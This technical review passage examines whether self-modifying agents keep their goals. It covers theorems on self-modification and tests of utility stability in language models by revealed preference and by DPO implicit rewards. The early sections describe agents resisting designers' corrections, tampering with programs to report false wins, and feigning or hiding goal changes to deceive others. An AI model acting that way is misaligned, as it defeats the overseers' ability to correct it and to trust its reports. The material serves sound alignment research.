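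The proof is by induction. Suppose an agent acting optimally considers switching to a policy that would respond suboptimally to some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a positive probability, so the new policy has strictly lower expected utility than the original, and the agent would not choose it. The next policy is therefore also optimal, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

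The theorem does not prevent every kind of cheating. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins. When an agent chooses an easily satisfied utility function, Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that observers had misidentified its goal. If the agent was always trying to maximise a number stored inside it, chess was only a means, and its final goal stayed the same when it found an easier way to raise the number. On that reading, the hedonistic agent keeps the same objective when it changes its code to "return 1".

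If the designers of a realistic agent made a mistake in its original utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to change as the agent learned what people value, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns this. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, whether language models resisted or accepted changes to their values or goals depended on the model and the set-up.

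An agent can avoid the conflict with learning if its fixed utility function already specifies how its aims depend on what it finds out. Miller and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Learning the answer changes what the agent pursues but not its utility function.

### One safe policy or only safe policies

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He assumed that gamma is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, the agent never changes its policy.

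His proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to make a better choice than the agent's own at some later point. But the agent's own policy by definition makes the best available choice at every point, and the available choices include switching.

Hibbard concludes that the agent will change neither its utility function nor its discount factor. In the two-route world, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would refuse to lower it to 0.5, because its successor would then take the direct road. At 0.9, that road is worth 1 and the other route is worth 1.35. The gym-goer is not a counterexample, because the proof requires a constant discount factor and the gym-goer discounts hyperbolically.

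According to Hibbard, an agent can still improve its beliefs by judging models of the world on how well they fit past observations, which is how his agents already learn. If the agent judged its present model by that model's own predictions, the model would always look correct. Utility functions and discount factors can't be tested against past observations, so the agent can judge them only by the future it expects them to produce.

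Hibbard's result is weaker than the one by Everitt and colleagues because it requires a strict improvement before the agent changes itself. The agent therefore stays unchanged whenever there is a tie, so the result shows only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification. Everitt and colleagues point out that such a policy exists even for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess player values refusing to modify itself and switching to "return 1" equally, at 6, so both are optimal.

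All optimal policies for realistic agents are provably safe, however the agent breaks ties. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but no rewrite it chooses will lower its expected utility as measured by its original utility function. A designer who cannot control how an agent breaks ties needs this stronger guarantee.

### How the agent's test differs from formal equivalence

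Even the stronger theorem covers only the actions the agent actually takes, so it does not show that the agent's utility function stays the same. Everitt and colleagues note that a later policy may act badly in situations that should never arise.

The earlier agent can go to A, B or C for rewards of 3, 2 and 1. If it is certain that A will stay open, it is indifferent to changing the rewards to 3, 1 and 2, because it will go to A either way. Under the policy-order theorem, the new rewards are still a different objective. If the agent thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding A closed, the change would lower its expected reward under its current function by 0.001. It would then refuse the change unless the new function saved storage or computing time worth more than 0.001 to it.

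So an agent can act optimally by its original function for years after acquiring a different one. If its operators then move it somewhere it never expected to be, it may do things the original agent would have refused to do. A developer could find the difference by comparing the two functions, but not by checking whether the agent willingly accepted each change.

An agent may care about an affine change to its utility function, even if the new function is formally equivalent to the old one, because the change can affect how other agents treat it. For example, if several agents agree to maximise the sum of their utility functions, each has a good reason to multiply its own by 10 first, because that gives its preferences more weight in the sum.

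| Change | Formally the same objective? | Would a realistic agent accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| u to 2u + 5, with nobody else involved | yes | indifferent |
| u to 10u, before others add up the functions | yes | yes |
| Rewards of 3, 2, 1 to 3, 1, 2, with A certain to stay open | no | indifferent |
| Paperclips to staples | no | no |
| Paperclips to the mixed goal, with the neighbour's help | no | yes |

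### Changing goals to influence others

The mixed goal does not contradict the theorems, because they assume that the environment never responds to the modification itself, and the neighbour with the wire breaks both versions of that assumption. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations depend on its ordinary actions but not on its choice of policy or utility function. Hibbard assumes that nothing outside the agent can read its program.

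Miller and colleagues argue that such cases could be common. They list three conditions that probably account for most of them:

- the agent expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it changes the function;
- it cares how other agents will treat it;
- other agents can observe its utility function at least in part.

The first condition is probably enough by itself, but Miller and colleagues expect it to hold only when the other two do. They argue that a successor's behaviour can be better by the old function because changing the function can itself be part of the best behaviour, as when a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its goal. Otherwise, the agent could apparently behave as the successor would and keep its old function.

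Promises work in a similar way. In one of their examples, an agent promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose her being nice adds 10 to the agent's utility and giving the reward subtracts 3. Once she has been nice, the agent does better by breaking the promise. Alice foresees this and isn't nice, so the agent gets 0. If the agent visibly changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking promises, keeping the promise gives it 7 and breaking it gives 5. Alice can then trust the agent, which gets 7 by its old function as well as its new one. A penalty below 3 would not persuade her.

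An agent can gain from a change that makes it less cooperative in bargaining. If two agents must agree on how to split $100, one that would hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both have made this change, they cannot agree and both get nothing. An agent might also benefit from its enemies' hostility. A paperclip maximiser could adopt an intense dislike of green paperclips, so that enemies who want to hurt it make green paperclips and increase the total number of paperclips.

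A change that builds trust can leave an agent worse off. Miller and colleagues describe an agent defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if it can't tell which it is. An agent that cannot lie will announce when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If a raid lowers the agent's utility by 2 and losing the castle lowers it by 10, the honest agent loses 5 on average, while an agent known to lie loses 2.

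The strongest objection to this argument is that pretending to change is often better than changing. If the paperclip maximiser could get the neighbour's wire while secretly keeping u, it would make 240 paperclips instead of 120. Suppose the neighbour gives nothing if it detects the pretence, so the agent makes its usual 100. If the pretence works with probability q, the agent expects 100 + 140q paperclips, which is more than 120 when q is above 1/7. A sincere change is therefore better only if the neighbour can detect pretence more than about 86% of the time.

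Miller and colleagues accept that the agent would prefer to deceive, and they expect other agents to look for evidence that is hard to fake. An agent might show its code, or a group of agents might submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. Even then, an agent could hide a mechanism that later restores its old utility function. Its successor would not want this, and would spend resources searching for such a mechanism.

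A reputation for honesty can also make a change unnecessary when the same agents deal with each other repeatedly. Miller and colleagues reply that the ability to self-modify weakens reputation, because an agent that has cheated can win back trust by changing its utility function. And once others know that an agent could make itself honest, it looks dishonest if it doesn't.

The strength of these pressures depends on how much competition an agent faces. An agent far more powerful than any other has little reason to change its goals for anyone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the opposite extreme, in which many agents with the same technology compete for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the agents do not coordinate to limit the competition.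 Under these conditions, if giving more weight to being a good ally or a dangerous enemy always brings in more resources, the survivors will have given up almost everything else they cared about.

Coalitions weaken this result. When a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt half of the other's goal, neither keeps its original objective, but their combined weight on paperclips stays the same. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this partly undercuts their case.

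### A series of acceptable changes

Formal equivalence carries over from one update to the next, but passing the agent's own test does not, because each change gives the agent a new standard for judging the next one. Miller and colleagues extend the example of the paperclip and thumbtack maximisers to show how bad the outcome can be.

The two agents now value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. Each item has a weight of one half, so war is worth 40 and giving in is worth 100, and both agents give in. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, having accepted two changes that each scored higher under the utility function it had at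 the time.

The agent could have protected itself by adding a clause to its first new function forbidding any later change that would be worse by the original function. In the example, the clause would have ruled out giving in, since 40 paperclips are better than none. But the clause also makes every later change depend on the original goal, and a thumbtack maximiser may not trust a partner that will value thumbtacks only as long as doing so serves its goal of making paperclips.

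### Agents that misjudge their successors

A realistic agent in the theorems never makes a mistake about which action is best. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) replace this assumption with several kinds of limited error. They measure the loss at step t as the value, according to the original goal, that the agent could still obtain from that point on but the modified agent fails to obtain.

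The worst case is an agent that picks actions slightly below the best. If its choices can fall short by up to ε in expected utility, then after t steps of possible self-modification the loss can reach

min(ε / gammaᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − gamma)),

up to a constant factor. The loss grows because of discounting. A loss of 1 at step 50 counts for only about 0.006 at step 1 when gamma is 0.9, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a successor that behaves well now and badly later. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.01 at step 1, about 0.03 at step 11 and about 1.7 at step 50. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is all the value there is to lose. At a gamma of 0.99, the loss doesn't reach its maximum until about step 918.

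Agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong information do not deteriorate in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider errors in the utility function, in beliefs about the environment and in the discount factor. In each case, the ability to self-modify does not increase the worst possible loss. For example, an error of ε in the utility function causes a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − gamma), however long the agent runs. With ε at 0.01 and gamma at 0.9, that limit is 0.2. Such an agent refuses any change that looks worse by its nearly correct standard, so its original error stays the same size, but it would also refuse to let its designers correct that error.

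These are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself completely at any step and that no human operator corrects it. They do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this fast. But the result limits how much the theorem can reassure developers about realistic agents, because an agent that almost always chooses well and tries to preserve its goal can still end up with a successor that serves the goal badly.

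## Testing whether one stable utility function explains choices over time

The comparisons so far require a utility or reward function for each version of an agent, but often there is only a record of what the agent chose. Economists can test whether a single utility function could have produced all the choices in such a record. They developed the test to study consumers, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to language models.

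### Revealed preference and GARP

The record lists each purchase and the prices at the time. If an agent buys one bundle of goods when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the bundle it bought. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less than the agent spent.

Suppose an agent buys two goods. When their prices are 1 and 2, it buys one unit of the first and two of the second, written (1, 2). Later, when the prices are 2 and 1, it buys (2, 1).

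| Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Each time, the agent spent 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4. It therefore strictly preferred (1, 2) to (2, 1) the first time and (2, 1) to (1, 2) the second. No single utility function fits, because each bundle would need a higher utility than the other.

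The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this to chains of any length. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B, the agent must never have bought B when A cost less, because that would create a preference cycle with a strict step.

The test has to exclude trivial utility functions. A function that gives every bundle the same utility is consistent with any purchase, because every bundle maximises it. Economists therefore require that, for every bundle, some slightly different bundle has higher utility.

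### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed that this test is exact. A finite list of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if it is rationalizable, meaning that some utility function of the permitted kind could have produced it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives a third equivalent condition, which a computer can check by linear programming. There must be a number u and a positive number λ for each choice, such that

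u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t · p_t · (x_s − x_t)

for every pair of choices s and t. Here x_t is the bundle bought at prices p_t, so p_t · (x_s − x_t) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at those prices. The number u_t is the utility of bundle t, and λ_t is the value of a little extra money at the time. The inequality limits how much better bundle s can be than bundle t. If it were better by more than the value of the extra money it cost, the agent should have bought less of bundle t and moved some way towards bundle s.

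In the example, the two inequalities are u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

When the numbers exist, they define a utility function U(x), which is the smallest value of u_t + λ_t · p_t · (x − x_t) over all choices t. The inequalities ensure that U(x_t) equals u_t. Any bundle the agent could have afforded at time t cost no more than x_t, so its utility is at most u_t. The agent therefore bought a best affordable bundle every time.

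The inequalities rule out any cycle with a strict step, because a revealed preference can only lead to a bundle with the same or a lower u, and a strict one always leads to a lower u. The harder part of the proof shows that GARP guarantees that the numbers exist.

Any increasing transformation of U leads to the same purchases, so this utility is ordinal. Other utility functions may also fit the recorded choices but rank untested bundles differently.

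### Measuring the size of a failure

Few people pass the test exactly. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. Researchers therefore usually report a score, Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI).

The CCEI counts the chosen bundle as revealed preferred to another only if the other would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent. Lowering e first discards comparisons between bundles that cost nearly the same. The CCEI is the highest value of e up to which the remaining comparisons are consistent, so it is 1 for choices that satisfy GARP.

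In the example, when the agent bought either bundle, the other would have cost 4/5 as much. For any e above 0.8, both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At e = 0.8, neither preference is strict, so the CCEI is 0.8. A single utility function can explain the choices if the agent is allowed to waste up to 20% of its budget.

The CCEI can be 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose an agent buys (2, 0) at prices of 1 and 1, when (1, 1) would have cost the same. It then buys (1, 1) for 3 at prices of 1 and 2, when (2, 0) would have cost 2. This violates GARP, but any e below 1 discards the first comparison and removes the contradiction. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the researcher draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the agent always spends its whole budget.

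Another measure is the amount of money a trader could extract from the agent's inconsistency. In the original example, the agent spent a total of 10, but buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost a total of 8, so a trader could in principle take the difference of 2. Such "money pump" measures are positive exactly when GARP fails, but a tiny change in a purchase can make them jump.

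### Changes that the test misses

Suppose both goods always cost 1. With an income of 5, an agent buys (5, 0). Later, with an income of 10, it buys (0, 10). These choices satisfy GARP, even though the agent's tastes seem to have reversed. The second choice reveals a preference for (0, 10) over (5, 0), but the first doesn't reveal the opposite preference, because the agent couldn't afford (0, 10) at the time.

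A utility function that adds up the units explains both purchases, because it makes every way of spending the whole budget equally good. A function under which the agent moves from the first good to the second as it gets richer also explains them. Passing the test therefore shows only that a single utility function could have produced all the choices.

Budgets that cross are more informative. Suppose the agent has an income of 10 both times. It buys only the first good at prices of 2 and 1, getting (5, 0), and then only the second at prices of 1 and 2, getting (0, 5). Each bundle would have cost only 5 when the agent spent 10 on the other, so GARP fails and the CCEI is 0.5. Researchers check whether a set of budgets is demanding enough by simulating agents that choose at random and counting how many pass.

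There is a stricter test for choices among securities that each pay 1 in a particular state of the world. In 2015 Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition for a finite set of such choices to fit one set of beliefs and one concave utility function for money, meaning that each extra unit of money is worth no more than the last.

For example, suppose one security pays if it snows and the other if the weather is clear. An agent spends its whole budget of 5.5 on snow securities at a price of 1.1, when clear-weather securities cost 1. Later, when both cost 1, it spends its whole budget of 10 on clear-weather securities. These choices satisfy GARP for the same reason as before. But buying only snow securities at the higher price means the agent considered snow more likely, and buying only clear-weather securities at equal prices means it considered clear weather at least as likely.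 No single set of beliefs fits both choices, provided money is worth the same to the agent in either weather. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to a language model.

### Testing two periods separately and together

If the choices fail the test, the agent's objective may have changed, the agent may have made mistakes, or it may never have had a utility function. A developer can narrow these down by testing the January choices, the June choices, and then both sets together. If the January choices fail on their own, a later change of objective can't be the whole explanation. If each month's choices pass separately but the combined set fails, each month fits some utility function, but no single function fits both.

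Each separate test needs enough choices to be informative. If one purchase in the first table came from January and the other from June, each month would pass its test automatically, because a single choice can't be inconsistent with itself.

An agent that makes occasional mistakes is more likely to fail the combined test than a single month's test, even if it has not changed, because the combined record has more pairs of choices that could conflict. With 25 choices a month, each month has 300 pairs, while the combined record has 1,225, of which 625 consist of one choice from each month. A fair comparison needs a baseline, such as two batches of 25 choices from the January version. If those two batches together have a CCEI of 0.97, the same score for January and June together is no evidence of change.

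### Changes of taste for one good

Economists can also allow for a change and estimate its size. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, do this for a consumer whose taste for one good varies. In period t the consumer maximises

v(x) + α_t · g,

where g is the amount of good 1 in bundle x. The base utility function v never changes, but the taste term α_t may differ in every period. Afriat's inequalities then become

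v_s − v_t + α_t · (g_s − g_t) ≤ λ_t · p_t · (x_s − x_t),

with the further condition that α_t is at most λ_t times the price of good 1.

Dividing α_t by λ_t converts the taste term into money. If the taste term is negative, the consumer behaves like someone with the base utility function who faces a higher price for good 1. Adams and colleagues call this price the virtual price, and compare a campaign that makes people like a product less to a tax on it.

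A taste term can explain the purchases in the first table. Suppose that by the second purchase, the agent would pay 1.1 more for each unit of good 1 than its base utility function implies. The virtual prices are then 0.9 and 1 instead of 2 and 1. At those prices, the bundle the agent bought costs 2.8 and the other costs 2.9, so the other is no longer affordable and the contradiction disappears.

An explanation like this is nearly always available. Adams and colleagues prove that if the quantity of good 1 is different in every period, changes in taste for that good alone can explain any finite record of purchases, provided the changes can be as large and as frequent as needed. If good 1 has an extremely high virtual price in every period, the cost of a bundle depends almost entirely on how much of good 1 it contains. The consumer could then have afforded another period's bundle only if it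 contained less of good 1. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred only to bundles with less of good 1, so revealed preferences cannot form a cycle.

The size of the taste change is therefore more informative than the fact that some change fits the choices. Adams and colleagues use a quadratic programme to find the taste terms with the smallest sum of squares, setting the first period's taste term to 0 and fixing its λ.

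Which taste change is smallest, however, depends on whether it is measured in utility or in money. In the example, with λ₁ set to 1, the programme gives a taste term of 2 with λ₂ at 1, so the agent's willingness to pay for good 1 rises by 2. The rise of 1.1 also fits, but it requires a taste term of 11 with λ₂ at 10. Adams and colleagues accept that their taste terms have meaning only relative to a particular numerical scale for v.

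They applied the method to British spending on tobacco between 1980 and 2000, when the price of tobacco rose considerably relative to that of other goods. They studied people who were 25 to 35 in 1980 and grouped them by education and how heavily they smoked. Rising incomes can stop budgets from crossing, so they estimated what each group would have bought with a budget just large enough to buy its previous bundle.

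Prices alone couldn't explain the choices of any group. Among light and moderate smokers, tastes shifted away from tobacco significantly more for those who had stayed at school past the minimum leaving age. Among heavy smokers, the education groups did not differ significantly. When Adams and colleagues also separated light from heavy drinkers, they found that the tastes of people who both smoked and drank heavily had changed very little at either level of education.

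Because the survey interviewed different households each year, Adams and colleagues had to assume that changes in price and taste did not alter the ranking of smokers within each education group.

Their "taste" also includes beliefs. Over the same period, many more people came to believe that smoking causes heart disease. Someone who quit for that reason may have valued health and the pleasure of smoking exactly as before.

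### One change at an unknown time

A model that allows only one change in utility is easier to refute. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (Aprem and Krishnamurthy, 2016) models an agent that maximises a utility function v(x) until some unknown date. From that date on, the agent maximises v(x) plus a fixed positive amount for each unit of each good. The method tries every possible date and checks whether a version of Afriat's inequalities has a solution.

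Suppose the agent in the first table makes four purchases, alternating between its original two at the same prices as before. Wherever we place a single change in taste, at least one side of it contains both kinds of purchase, so the single-change model fails. The model of Adams and colleagues can still explain the purchases with a taste that switches back and forth. The drawback of the extra restriction is that the single-change model also fails for an agent whose tastes changed twice, or changed in a way that a fixed amount per unit can't represent.

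Measurement errors can make the inequalities fail even at the correct date. For each date, Aprem and Krishnamurthy calculate the smallest allowance for error that would make all the inequalities hold, and they choose the date that needs the least. They then reject the model if that allowance is larger than random noise would plausibly require. This assumes they know the distribution of the noise. In simulations, their method detected changes about as well as CUSUM, a standard method, which used the exact utility functions from before and after the change.

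They also tested it on data from April 2005 from a Yahoo! game in which players traded imaginary shares in technologies. In the market for two wireless technologies, WiFi and WiMAX, the data from 1 to 17 April passed the ordinary test, but the data from 1 to 29 April failed it. The model with one change fitted the data when the change was dated 18 April, around the time Intel announced a WiMAX chip. The smallest shift that fitted was 0 for WiFi and 5.9 for WiMAX.

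The date is plausible, but the data don't fit the theory well. The number of searches for each technology served as its price, and its share price served as the quantity bought. The players may not have had a budget in those terms, so the failure over the whole month may not be evidence about their preferences.

### Comparing groups when nobody is in both

Sometimes researchers have no record of the same agent before and after a change. Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests whether people have the same preferences in a couple as they do when single, without tracking anyone as they enter or leave a relationship. The main difficulty is that the data on couples show only what the two partners bought together.

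Hubner's method replaces each partner's preferences in a couple with those of a single person and checks whether the couple's purchases still make sense as a joint decision. If they don't, at least one partner's preferences must differ from those of the single counterpart. One mismatch is weak evidence against stable preferences, because preferences vary between people. But if preferences are stable, some mixture of the matches that pass the check must reproduce the overall spending patterns of couples, single men and single women.

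Hubner rejects the hypothesis that preferences are stable in Dutch, Russian and Spanish household panels. The test also assumes a model of how couples form and make decisions, so a fault in that model could partly explain the rejection.

### Budget choices by language models

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) were the first to give a language model these budget tasks, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They repeated each set of 25 choices 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

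| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way round | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The numbers are average CCEIs. With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, and the tasks were demanding enough that 99.9% of simulated random agents violated GARP. GPT-3.5's scores fell sharply when the prompt stated how many points one unit cost instead of how many units one point bought, although the budgets were the same. They also fell when the model had to pick from a list. People's scores fell too, but by less. GPT-3.5's high scores were therefore partly a result of the wording.

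In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risky-asset and money-sharing tasks with four newer models. They compared asking the 25 questions one at a time with asking them all in a single prompt, and compared free answers with choices from a list of 21 options. The table gives average CCEIs, first for risky assets and then for sharing.

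| Model | One at a time, free answer | All in one prompt | List of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The format hardly affected the two larger models but made the two smaller ones much less consistent. A developer who changed the format between two tests of a small model could easily mistake the effect for a change in the model.

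Wang and colleagues also told the models to answer as people of various ages, sexes, ethnic groups, education levels and occupations. None of these instructions significantly changed the CCEI. But in a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, similar instructions significantly changed the average decision in 36% of comparisons. An instruction can therefore change what a model prefers without making it less consistent. The evidence on consistency is mixed, though. According to Andrews, a 2025 study by Wen found that roles such as "biotechnology expert" made models substantially less likely to satisfy GARP.

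Other 2026 work supports the view that consistency depends on the setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models were mostly consistent about economic content but less so when economically irrelevant features changed. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the one they picked. They found fewer preference cycles in more capable models.

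### Comparing versions of one model

None of these studies combines the choices of successive versions of one model and tests them together. The 2025 study of four models compares only the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and finds that lists of options reduced consistency in GPT-3.5 but don't in GPT-4o.

Two versions can both have a perfect score and opposite preferences. Suppose one version always spends its whole budget on the first good and the next version always spends it on the second. Each has a CCEI of 1, but their combined choices include (5, 0) at prices of 2 and 1 and (0, 5) at prices of 1 and 2, so the combined CCEI is at most 0.5.

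The closest existing work combines choices from different models. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models how far they agreed with five statements, including one that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, a model picked from 100 combinations of answers that all used up the same budget, so a bigger move on one question left less for the others. A move of the same size used more of the budget on some questions than on others.

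Seror then compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated agents that picked at random from the same options. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of the random agents, while about two would be expected to do so by chance.

For these seven, Seror drew 20 rounds from each model, combined them, and looked for the largest group of models whose choices were jointly consistent. He then repeated the search among the remaining models until every model was in a group. Over 500 draws, pairs of models landed in the same group between 24% and 48% of the time. Seror interprets this as a sign that the models share a core of moral reasoning but have real differences.

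The standard for joint consistency was lenient because e was set at 0.333, the lowest CCEI among the seven models. A rejected answer counted as evidence only if it would have used no more than a third of the budget. Scores were low partly because the 100 options might not include a model's most preferred answer. The 24% and 48% figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how often two batches of choices from the same model would land in the same group.

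The method would work for successive versions of one model if the developer added that baseline. Each version would need the same budgets, wording and system prompt. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because there is no clear reason to expect consistent answers across roles.

### Training models to be consistent

Andrews also proposes using the index in training. The developer would generate budget problems, record the model's choices and penalise it by 1 − CCEI, without needing human labels. Including several wordings of the same problem would also penalise the model for answering them inconsistently, the weakness Chen and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

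Aguiar and Kashaev point out that the CCEI is sensitive to the design of the test, and that someone would have to choose how much weight the penalty gets. They use GARP to generate training data instead. They further trained Chronos-2, a time-series forecasting model, on the purchases of 40,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP, keeping another 10,000 for validation. They then used it to predict the choices of the 154 people in the experiment described earlier. The extra training reduced its errors by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices. It therefore improved predictions of people who are only roughly consistent, but this doesn't show that the forecasting model has stable preferences of its own.

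Training a model to be consistent would not keep its objective the same, because GARP does not restrict what the agent prefers. It could make a change in the objective easier to detect, since a model that makes fewer mistakes is less likely to fail a combined test because of mistakes alone. A developer who wanted to preserve the objective could add the previous version's choices to each training batch, so that the penalty also covered contradictions between versions. The new version could still differ from the old one on budgets that are not in the recorded data.

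## Comparing the implicit rewards of language model versions

A record of purchases shows only which options an agent chose. A language model offers more evidence, because anyone who can see its output probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give any answer to a prompt. With certain training methods, these probabilities determine a reward function, up to a small set of invariances. The developer could then calculate and compare the reward functions of last month's version and this month's.

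### Tuning with a penalty for change

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then tune it with human judgements, which they typically collect by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to these judgements and train the language model to give answers that score highly. A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, so the training also penalises the language model for diverging from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of tuning.

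For a prompt x, the tuned model π maximises

average of r(x, y) − beta · average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where y is an answer, π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the tuned and reference models give it, and both averages are over the tuned model's answers. Logarithms here are natural. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Beta is the weight on the penalty, so a higher beta makes the model respond less to reward. The beta of a Boltzmann-rational agent has the opposite effect.

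Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the reference model gives each with probability 0.5. Beta is 1, and the rewards are log 4, or about 1.39, for the first answer and 0 for the second. A model that always gives the first answer has an average reward of 1.39 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.69. A model that stays at the reference has an average reward of 0.69 and no penalty, so its total is also 0.69. The highest possible total is 0.92, which a model reaches by giving the first answer 80% of the time, with an average reward of 1.11 and a penalty of 0.19.

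The general solution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best model, call the right-hand side π*. The penalised objective can be rewritten as beta · log Z(x) minus beta times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*. In the example, the two answers have weights of 0.5 × 4 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Z is therefore 2.5, and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

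### From probabilities back to a reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = beta · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + beta · log Z(x).

The first term is the implicit reward, and the second depends only on the prompt. If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.5 each, the tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and beta is 1, then the implicit rewards are log 1.6 = 0.47 and log 0.4 = −0.92. They differ by log 4, as do the original rewards.

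Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human preferences, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))). Human comparisons can therefore reveal only the gap between the two rewards. If the gap is log 4, people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Since Z(x) cancels from the gap, a developer can adjust the language model directly until its implicit rewards fit the human judgements. This method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

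Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, and they prove two lemmas:

- Equivalent reward functions predict the same human preferences.
- Equivalent reward functions have the same best model in the penalised problem.

Both hold because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that potential shaping reduces to this shift when a whole answer counts as a single step.

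For a given reference and beta, each equivalence class contains exactly one implicit reward, which serves as the canonical form of the class. In the example, subtracting log Z = 0.92 from both rewards changes (1.39, 0) to (0.47, −0.92).

### What comparing two versions amounts to

The DPO paper is about training one model, but its definitions also determine when two versions have equivalent implicit rewards. The following is a derivation from those definitions. Let versions A and B have the same reference model and the same beta. The difference between their implicit rewards is

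r_B(x, y) − r_A(x, y) = beta · log(π_B(y|x) / π_A(y|x)).

The reference model cancels. For the two rewards to be equivalent, the right-hand side must equal some f(x) that depends only on the prompt. Then π_B(y|x) = π_A(y|x) · exp(f(x)/beta) for every answer y. Each version's probabilities add up to 1, so exp(f(x)/beta) must be 1, and both versions must assign the same probability to any given answer.

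Comparing implicit rewards therefore reduces to comparing behaviour. Any difference in output probabilities, even a change in wording habits, counts as a changed objective. Measuring the size of the change also only compares behaviour, because the average difference in implicit reward over B's answers is beta times the KL divergence between the versions.

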